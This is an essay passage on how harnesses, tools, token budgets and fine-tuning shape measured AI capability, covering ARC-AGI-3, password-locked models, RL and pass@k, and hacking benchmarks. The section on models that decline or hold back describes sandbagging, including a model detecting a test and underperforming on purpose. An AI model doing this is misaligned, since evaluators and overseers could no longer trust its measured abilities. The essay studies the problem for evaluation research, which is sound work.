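Supplying memory helps most when a model has lost it. METR compared its own fairly simple agents with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant advantage for the commercial harnesses. This is probably because METR's agents already kept a usable history and could run commands, so the commercial products had no comparable gap to fill. In tests of hacking, too, a weak harness can make a model seem less capable than it is.

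Adding software around the model can even lower its score. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone competition for open-source entries, which closed on 30 June, with a small Qwen model that played by writing and running Python. The team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it was given hand-made tools. They credited their gains to better models and to showing the board as an image as well as text.

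The third-place entry included software to propose several moves, score them and choose among them, plus an optional check on the model's confidence, but its best run had all of these features turned off.

Tufa's harness also gives reason to qualify OpenAI's account of truncation. Like the official harness, it deleted the oldest messages so that a game could continue indefinitely, and it still won. Its model could keep the state of the game in Python variables, so what it had learned from a message may have survived the message's deletion. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, kept the history in an external log and let the model look up the parts it needed. It reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with this design. The model must be able to get the information when it needs it, but keeping a long conversation is only one way to provide it.

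The benefit may also depend on the model. In Liu's experiment, the choice of harness components mattered much less for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the small Llama model. Astra gained 36 points or more from the Provider Adapter, which doesn't fit a simple rule that strong models need less help. But Liu's tasks involved looking up facts in a few documents, which doesn't require remembering hundreds of moves.

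By November the leading models were scoring at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't include the harness behind each score, though its figure for GPT-6 is the one from the Provider Adapter. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. If the two Claude models had the same memory features, almost all of the difference between their scores comes from the models themselves.

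## When further training unlocks a skill, was the skill already there?

Adding commas to a number or keeping a model's earlier reasoning in view doesn't change its weights, so if the model then succeeds, and the help didn't give away the answer, it already had the ability. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further. If a model fails a task but passes after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or taught it a new one. Both can produce the same improvement in scores. But bringing out an existing skill may take little money and data, while teaching a new one usually takes more of both.

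A language model gives almost any string of words some probability above zero, so technically it can already produce almost any correct answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model can produce in practice, with limited attempts, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes those outputs more likely, and creation if it adds new outputs to the set. By this definition, whether a skill was already there depends on how many attempts and how much search and training are allowed.

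*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself, so it can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French dictionary. A skill that ten training examples would bring out, but no prompt does, isn't a capability under this definition, though it may be under Li and Liu's.

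### Signs that training revealed a skill

One sign that a model already had a skill is that it needs only a few training examples to show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single example can show the model which kind of answer the tester wants, but it can't contain the rules of arithmetic. If one example makes a model good at sums, the rules were probably already in its weights.

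The same reasoning applies to the number of weights that have to change. A hundred weights of 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of text. That is enough to record which task to do but not to store a programming language.

Researchers also check whether training in one subject improves performance in another. If training on algebra alone restores a model's ability in geometry, the training can't have taught it geometry directly, though it may have taught something the two subjects share. Finally, they can give the model many attempts at the task before the further training. If it sometimes succeeds, the training only had to make success more frequent.

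None of these signs is conclusive. A model can learn a made-up rule such as "red cards count double" from one example and store it in a few bytes, even though it could not have known the rule beforehand.

### Models built to hide a skill

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a hidden skill, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in models on purpose. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

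Some experiments fine-tuned the locked model on worked answers. Others used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need them. The model attempts problems, a grader rewards correct attempts, and training makes similar outputs more likely.

| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Nearly all of the skill in programming, mathematics and multiple choice | Explaining faulty code |
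| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Part of the skill | Often far below the full skill, however many answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the skill in programming and explaining faulty code | Mathematics |

On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution.

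Reinforcement learning had trouble with mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it, so there were few correct attempts to reward. The method failed entirely on models locked to produce random tokens. In both cases the researchers had put the skill in the model, so failing to elicit a skill does not prove that it is missing.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked programming and mathematics in the same model with different passwords, and found that training on good answers in one subject usually unlocked the other. The lock also spread to subjects they had never locked, and training on those subjects was not very effective at removing it.

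Hofstätter and colleagues made the skill harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some using circuit breaking, which disrupts the network's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models.

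Skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones. The training that locked Greenblatt and colleagues' models also taught them to do the task well when the password was present, which may have made the skill unusually easy to unlock. When the researchers trained small networks with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

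These experiments show how elicitation can miss a skill a model already has. To find out how often training creates a new skill, researchers also need models they know lack that skill before training.

### Measuring how much the model had to learn

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many weights training has to change to bring out a latent skill. Fine-tuning 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and one with all its weights fine-tuned. Fine-tuning thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed rose with the number of weights trained along an S-shaped logistic curve, across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

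So few weights can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the skill was already there. But a pretrained model can also fail by answering in the wrong format. Formats are easy to learn, so some of the early gain could come from learning the format.

Donoway and colleagues measure information instead of counting weights. They show the model one training example at a time and record how surprising the correct answer is before the model trains on it. If the model gave that answer probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

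EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ − n·L

EDL stands for excess description length. pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th correct answer before training on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and both go from 3 bits per answer to 0.1. The first drops to 0.1 after one example, so its total is 12.9 bits and its EDL is 12.9 − (100 × 0.1) = 2.9 bits. The second drops evenly over the 100 examples, so its total is 155 bits and its EDL is 145 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed fifty times as much information.

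To test EDL, Donoway and colleagues controlled whether a model already had the relevant skill. Teaching it a skill such as multiplication in a different form beforehand cut the information it later needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, EDL fell to almost zero.

As the number of examples grew, the information per example fell steadily if the model already had the skill but rose at first if it didn't. One would expect that rise if a model has to see several parts of a skill before any of them helps much on new problems. *Bits That Count* reports experiments with the same measure in which, in many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance.

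EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. Donoway and colleagues worked it out only for fine-tuning on given answers, not for reinforcement learning. EDL also measures improvement in prediction regardless of how the model achieves it, so the made-up rule about red cards would have a low EDL despite being new. A low EDL shows that the skill was easy to bring out, which may be what a safety evaluator most needs to know, but it doesn't prove that the whole skill was there before training.

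### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Developers use reinforcement learning to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models, mostly with mathematics and programming problems that a computer can grade. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged many researchers' belief that this training taught models new ways to reason. They gave the base model, the one from before reinforcement learning, more attempts.

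Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually seem unable to solve it if tested only once. Over 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training raises its single-attempt score to 87%, the training may only have made the model produce reliably what it used to produce occasionally.

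The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with pictures.

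Even if training only changes how often a model produces solutions it could already find, the trained model can solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the expected share of problems solved within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem. Something similar happened in one of their training runs, where the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

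Li and Liu explain how a rare answer can become common without the model learning anything new. Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal result of such training is

new odds of a right answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the odds rise about 148-fold. An answer with a 2% chance has odds of 1 to 49, which become about 3 to 1, or 75%. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance rises only to about one in 7,000, and in practice the model may never produce it during training, so there would be nothing to reward. This second obstacle seems to matter more, because Yue and colleagues saw base models win with many attempts even when they trained without the penalty.

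They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect when training expands what a model can do, and the lack of expansion after reinforcement learning isn't just a flaw in the measure.

### Lucky guesses

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone picking at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

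In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its 32-billion-parameter base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

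Guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. Base models also caught up with trained models in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 such problems the base model answered, and for 4 of the 6 the trained model answered. The sample is small, but it shows that some of the base model's rare successes were real.

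Wen and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and one attempt in five is sound. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above that and faulty ones 0.16 below, so training favours sound reasoning even though the grader checks only answers. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that some attempts are already sound, so it explains how reinforcement learning amplifies good reasoning, not how it could create any.

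### Problems the base model never solves

A task on which the base model has no successes to amplify is a better test of whether training can create a skill. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted one from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

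Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't work, because every attempt failed and there was nothing to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped at first, but the model still almost never wrote a program that passed all of them. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose sharply. The finished model solved all the test puzzles.

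Zero successes in 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the chance of success was zero, but it makes an average success rate above about one in 4,000 unlikely. Under Li and Liu's definition, a skill that rare is out of reach on any ordinary budget, and they would credit its appearance to the new information in the partial rewards as much as to reinforcement learning. That seems right, because the partial credit gave the model information about which incomplete programs were on the right track, which neither the base model nor the plain pass-or-fail grade could provide.

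*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Some of the skills that Sun and colleagues trained were narrow, though. On another set of tasks, where models wrote programs to simulate a bouncing ball, training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar features, but poorly to cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as starting positions from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

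These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rewarding a model for problems it sometimes solves mostly makes those solutions more reliable. Rewarding partial progress on problems it never solves can produce a skill the model didn't have in any practical sense. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and left open whether longer training would change it. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind today's leading models.

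### Models that decline or hold back

A model may also have a skill and everything it needs to use it, but still not use it because a developer trained it to refuse. If a chatbot declines to help with a cyberattack, a test of hacking ability will record a failure. This kind of failure is at least easy to recognise, because the model refuses instead of making a bad attempt. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, a growing body of work indicates that many techniques meant to make models harmless, including some meant to delete dangerous knowledge, only hide the skill. A refusal therefore shows how the model responds when asked in that way, but doesn't show whether it has the skill.

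Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to recognise because the output looks like an honest attempt by a weaker system. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) describes it as an AI strategically doing worse than it could. Greenblatt and colleagues compare one version, in which a developer hides a model's abilities from auditors, to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. In another version, the model itself works out that it is being tested and holds back.

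A model can hold back without aiming to mislead a tester. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model can pick up such a habit by imitating how people write to one another.

Reading a failure as inability assumes that the system was trying. That assumption is reasonable for most of the failures in arithmetic, puzzles and pictures, and an experimenter can test for a missing part by supplying it. But if the model is holding back, a calculator or a better harness may change nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly blame the model's thinking. Extra attempts may not help either. The formula for pass@k treats each attempt as a fresh chance, but a password-locked model has learned to give the weak answer whenever the password is missing, so it keeps giving it.

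The two cases also call for different checks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, from fine-tuning a model on the specific dangerous task. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse, but it could still underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning on good answers recovered most of the ability that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden in their models, which is encouraging, but those models had no aim of their own in hiding it. This method also requires someone to write good answers, and there may be nobody who can when the skill exceeds the testers' own.

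## Is a notebook, a tool or a harness part of what is being tested?

Blaming a failure on a peripheral assumes a boundary between the system that thinks and the equipment it uses. For a person, the skull seems like the obvious boundary, though philosophers disagreed about this long before anyone had to decide the question for a language model. A model has no equally obvious boundary. It could go around a single forward pass, the weights, the text the model has written so far, or everything its developer runs behind the same interface.

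### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the turn, which takes about a second, or press a button and watch the shape turn, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, so does the button's, because the only difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it. They say the same of pen and paper in long multiplication.

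Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

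One objection is that real cognition goes wherever the person goes, whereas Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that reliable access is what matters, and that Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. They list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he gets the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and it is there because he once accepted it. They are unsure whether belief requires the fourth. They think the internet would lack several of these features for most people.

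Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that relying on a notebook doesn't make it part of one's memory, just as nerve cells drive muscles without being part of them. They illustrate this with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. For them, whether something is cognitive depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that cognition uses representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention, and that it works by causal processes so far found only in brains. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that minds could extend into objects but deny that any do.

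Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, so a part doesn't have to think to belong to something that does. This answers the joke but leaves open how much reliance is enough to make something a part. *Cognitive Spread*, by Adams and Maher (a different Adams), also rejects the charge of a fallacy, and suggests that cognition spreads across a coupled system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean.

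### Written steps, a calculator and a search engine

A model's written steps closely resemble Otto's notebook. The model wrote them, can access them in every forward pass, and usually treats them as correct. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in models' earlier answers, the models that couldn't reason in writing made more errors themselves, much as Otto would go to the wrong street if someone altered his notebook. The looped model that Geiping and colleagues built, which does its extra steps inside the network, is a counterpart to the brain implant. If those loops count as thinking, then by the Tetris argument written steps should too.

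On Adams and Aizawa's view, the tokens are like marks on paper, and only the forward passes could be cognitive. But to apply their test to the passes, we would have to decide whether the numbers inside a network have any meaning of their own, which is at least as hard as the original question.

Gertler restates the first half of Clark and Chalmers' argument with the example of a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her and consistently uses. An agent that always has a calculator fits this description, but one that gets a calculator only for a test doesn't. This difference hardly matters to a tester, because a calculator spoils a test of whether the model can multiply, even if it is part of the agent's mind.

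A search engine is the hardest to count as part of what is being tested. It returns other people's claims, which the model has not already accepted and should check. The weights also contain much that other people wrote, so outside origin can't be the whole objection. But a search can fetch the answer to the exact test question, as happened in many of the coding runs that Cursor examined.

Tools also reveal a weakness in the third feature of Otto's case, automatic trust. An agent that automatically trusts its calculator has this feature, but it will accept that 47 × 86 is 42 if the calculator malfunctions. Adams and Maher's condition seems more useful here, because a system that took responsibility for the result would notice that 42 is far too small.

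If an AI system does worse without its notebook, that doesn't settle whether the notebook is part of the system being tested. Clark and Chalmers point out that taking away the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of its brain would. Millière and Rathkopf write that where one draws the limits of a mechanism depends on the ability one wants to explain. An experiment can show what the notebook contributes, but testers have to choose whether to count it as part of the system, and their choice can suit the purpose of the test well or badly.

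### Four ways to draw the line

The arguments over ARC-AGI-3 supply four possible criteria. The table applies them to aids that a model might have in those games.

| Aid | Adds information about the task? | Works across unrelated tasks? | Can the model build it? | Did human testers have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning | No | Yes | No, but it can write notes | Yes |
| Code interpreter | Only what its programs compute | Yes | No, but it can write the programs | No |
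| Web search | Possibly the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-written strategy | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Picture of the board | No, if it also has the grid | Yes | With code | Yes |

The first criterion excludes the most extreme aid, a harness that ARC Prize released with *ARC-AGI-3*. It scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. A harness from the AI company Symbolica was a harder case. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, lairv passed on the developers' statement that it wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific and told readers to look at the prompts. Someone who had worked on an early version of the software answered that it was general, but that any harness has to explain how to use its tools, which depend on the application. The software can be general even if its prompts are specific to the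 benchmark, so a tester has to apply the criterion to the prompts as well as the code.

ARC Prize applied the second criterion when it took harnesses built around three public games and ran them on the full public set. The Duke harness's performance did not transfer, which shows that this check is good at catching hand-made strategies. But a calculator and a search engine both pass it easily, even though either can do the work that a test is meant to measure.

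Chollet prefers the third. In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, he wrote that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that needs a harness can make its own. GPT-6 Astra did some of this when ARC Prize gave it a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to navigate, then others to handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. But Astra didn't build the sandbox the programs ran in. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) studies a self-improving agent on the public games. Because the games' rules are hidden, the agent can't rely on task descriptions or specialised tools made by people.

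What a model can do for itself also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain of thought began as a technique that outside researchers added to models, before OpenAI built it into o1. The paper predicts that the best harness ideas will also be built into models. The same aid can therefore count as outside help at first and later as part of the model, even though its function hasn't changed.

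### Is eyesight a harness?

The fourth criterion, whether people had an equivalent, caused the sharpest dispute. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information, but the people saw a coloured board on a screen, while the models received a text version of each frame. In the discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, a user called causal objected that eyesight is a kind of harness that only humans were allowed, and suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to work from the raw data. Another user compared the models' task to transcribing speech from air-pressure readings, whereas people hear sound that the ear has already separated into frequencies.

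Chollet joked that ARC Prize could restrict the test to robots that came to its testing centre and used the keyboard, mouse and screen, which he said would be far harder for current AI. The user causal replied that this would give humans an even bigger advantage. A third user saw no problem, since people and models had each received their usual kind of input.

causal is right that identical information doesn't mean equal access to it. The studies of pictures found the same thing in reverse, when models did worse on a problem as an image than as text. ARC Prize tested people only with the screen, so its human scores can't show how they would have managed with rows of numbers.

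The evidence suggests that a lack of visual input does not explain the models' low scores. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 had solved a game through the same text interface, and Strands Agents later reported that its own harness beat every level without screenshots. Pictures may still help, as the winning team in the ARC Prize competition found.

Models sometimes had an advantage over the human testers too, because some harnesses gave them a code interpreter and the testers had none. The fourth criterion matters only for claims about how AI compares with people. A researcher can test whether a system can finish a game without knowing what aids the humans had.

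### One interface for all, or each system's own?

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the organisation puts no special human intelligence into a harness, because it isn't trying to get the highest possible score. According to The Decoder, Chollet also argues that a true AGI should manage the games without task-specific guidance, since ordinary people do.

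OpenAI argues for testing a model with the settings it was trained and deployed with. Its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so an interface that discards that reasoning puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. OpenAI says a generic harness like this had caused a surprisingly low public score before.

If each provider chooses its own harness, there is no obvious point at which to stop improving it. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize limits the Provider Adapter to features for managing context. It leaves code execution and other tools off by default and promises to declare any that it turns on. This answers a user in the Hacker News discussion who had asked why a Python interpreter was forbidden in the harness but acceptable behind the provider's interface.

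The policy also states that the two harnesses answer different questions and reports their scores separately, which seems to me the only sensible outcome.

Someone choosing a model to put inside their own software may care most about its score with the shared interface. A customer planning to use Codex needs the score with OpenAI's own settings. One model could win the first comparison and lose the second without either result being wrong. Neither comparison shows the most a model could do with a determined engineer's help.

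### Strange methods and endless excuses

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. Their example is a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. They argue that this model can add, because its method works on new sums. A table of memorised sums doesn't count as competence, because it is useless for any sum it doesn't contain.

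They consider the objection that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so the human way should be the standard. They accept the human way as a starting point, but not as a requirement. If the definition of an ability included how the human brain produces it, no experiment could show that a machine had it.

This standard helps us judge the odd rules that o3 and Gemini gave for ARC-style puzzles. A rule that sorts shapes by size and removes the first two fails if it removes the wrong shapes from the next grid, not merely because a person would have removed the top and bottom ones. The same reasoning applies to where a mechanism is located, so keeping memories in a text file is no worse than keeping them in a brain if the system can use them equally well.

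If testers take this generosity too far, no failure counts against a system. Success can also mislead, since a model that passes a test by replaying human moves hasn't learned the game. Testers can fix the list of aids before they see the results, so that nobody can later blame a failure on a missing aid. They can also run the same aids with a much weaker model, or with none. If the score hardly changes, the aids account for most of it, as in the game where a harness won half its matches without consulting a language model.

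### Naming the system

A claim about an ability should name the system, the test conditions and the aids the system had. For example, "GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with its reasoning retained between moves and long conversations compacted" is better than "GPT-6 Astra can win these games", which omits the conditions and the aids. Followers of Clark and Chalmers can accept the fuller claim, and so can followers of Adams and Aizawa, wherever they think Astra's mind ends.

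Reports of failures should also state the test conditions. Saying only that "o4-mini can't solve Checker Jumping" can suggest that its reasoning is at fault. Pushkin and Abbé's result holds for low reasoning effort, one move per call, simple voting and a board written as rows of identical letters. Listing these conditions shows what could be changed in the next experiment.

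## How far have tests understated dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or working with viruses. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before they release it. Overlooking a missing peripheral is therefore a more serious mistake here than in most tests. A user may supply the peripheral after release, and a developer that has published the weights can't take them back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the leading models with public weights did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

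METR (2024) advises testers to aim for the score a model could reach with plausible later improvements, because someone may fine-tune it, prompt it differently or otherwise modify it. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the measured one. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because a better method may always exist, but several teams have re-equipped a model that had failed and found out how much of the failure came from the test.

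### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. In some of them, a model received the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would make the program crash or misbehave. The model had to answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning, and it couldn't run the program. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that in their current state they weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

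Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought these conditions were unrealistically hard because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason in writing, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It checked every solution automatically and allowed up to 20 independent attempts.

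They reported that the top score on tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. That comparison combines better equipment with more attempts, but they also published the scores needed to separate the two. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test and equipment | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
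| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Meta's prompt with crash detector | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the equipment accounted for most of the improvement. On the harder memory tests, it added only 0.06 when the model had one attempt. Adding a crash detector, which made the program report memory errors consistently, raised the score more. Without the detector, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.12 on one attempt, so this repair to the test accounted for more than two-thirds of the rise from 0.12 to 0.32. Glazunov and Brand first reported 0.76 for the harder tests, but then noticed that many of the programs had an easy unintended solution. The table gives the scores after they removed it.

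Better equipment didn't help every model. With 20 attempts on the buffer overflow tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models can't reliably combine so many tools. But Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, which Meta's prompt didn't do. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its low score may also have come partly from a vague instruction.

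### Simple agents on a school-level hacking test

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzles come from a practice site for high-school students. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it tried, which suggested that models had little ability to hack.

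Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 puzzles in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The rise from 29% to 95% doesn't measure an elicitation gap for any one model, because they used OpenAI's models and a slightly different selection of puzzles. Their own runs with GPT-4o give a fairer comparison. With a harness modelled on the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt each and 43 in ten attempts. With their improved harness, it solved 79 in five attempts.

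The original harness allowed ten actions, kept only the last five in the history and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues kept the full history, allowed 30 turns, installed common tools and had the model write down a thought before each action. When they removed features from their best agent one at a time, the largest loss was only 8 puzzles, from removing the feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format. The original score was low because of several modest shortcomings together.

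An agent occasionally submitted the flag of an unrelated puzzle, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to guess flags without solving the puzzles, it got 9 right, although 7 of those looked easy. Memorised flags would have inflated the final score, but they would also have helped GPT-4o in the weaker harness, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

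### Stopping too soon

A test can also miss an ability by ending the run before the model has finished. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes hacking tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so the models could keep working. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

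The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between 5 and 6 points. Almost anyone could afford a run, which cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more because they have to run many tasks many times.

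*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Building something like Naptime takes expertise, but this increase required no particular technical skill from the operator.

A low token limit is especially misleading for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about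 14 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour figure. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and AISI wrote that success rates without the lower limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

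In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared hacking with other subjects. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On five other benchmarks, they measured how much models gained from token budgets larger than published tests typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical maximum | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
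|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
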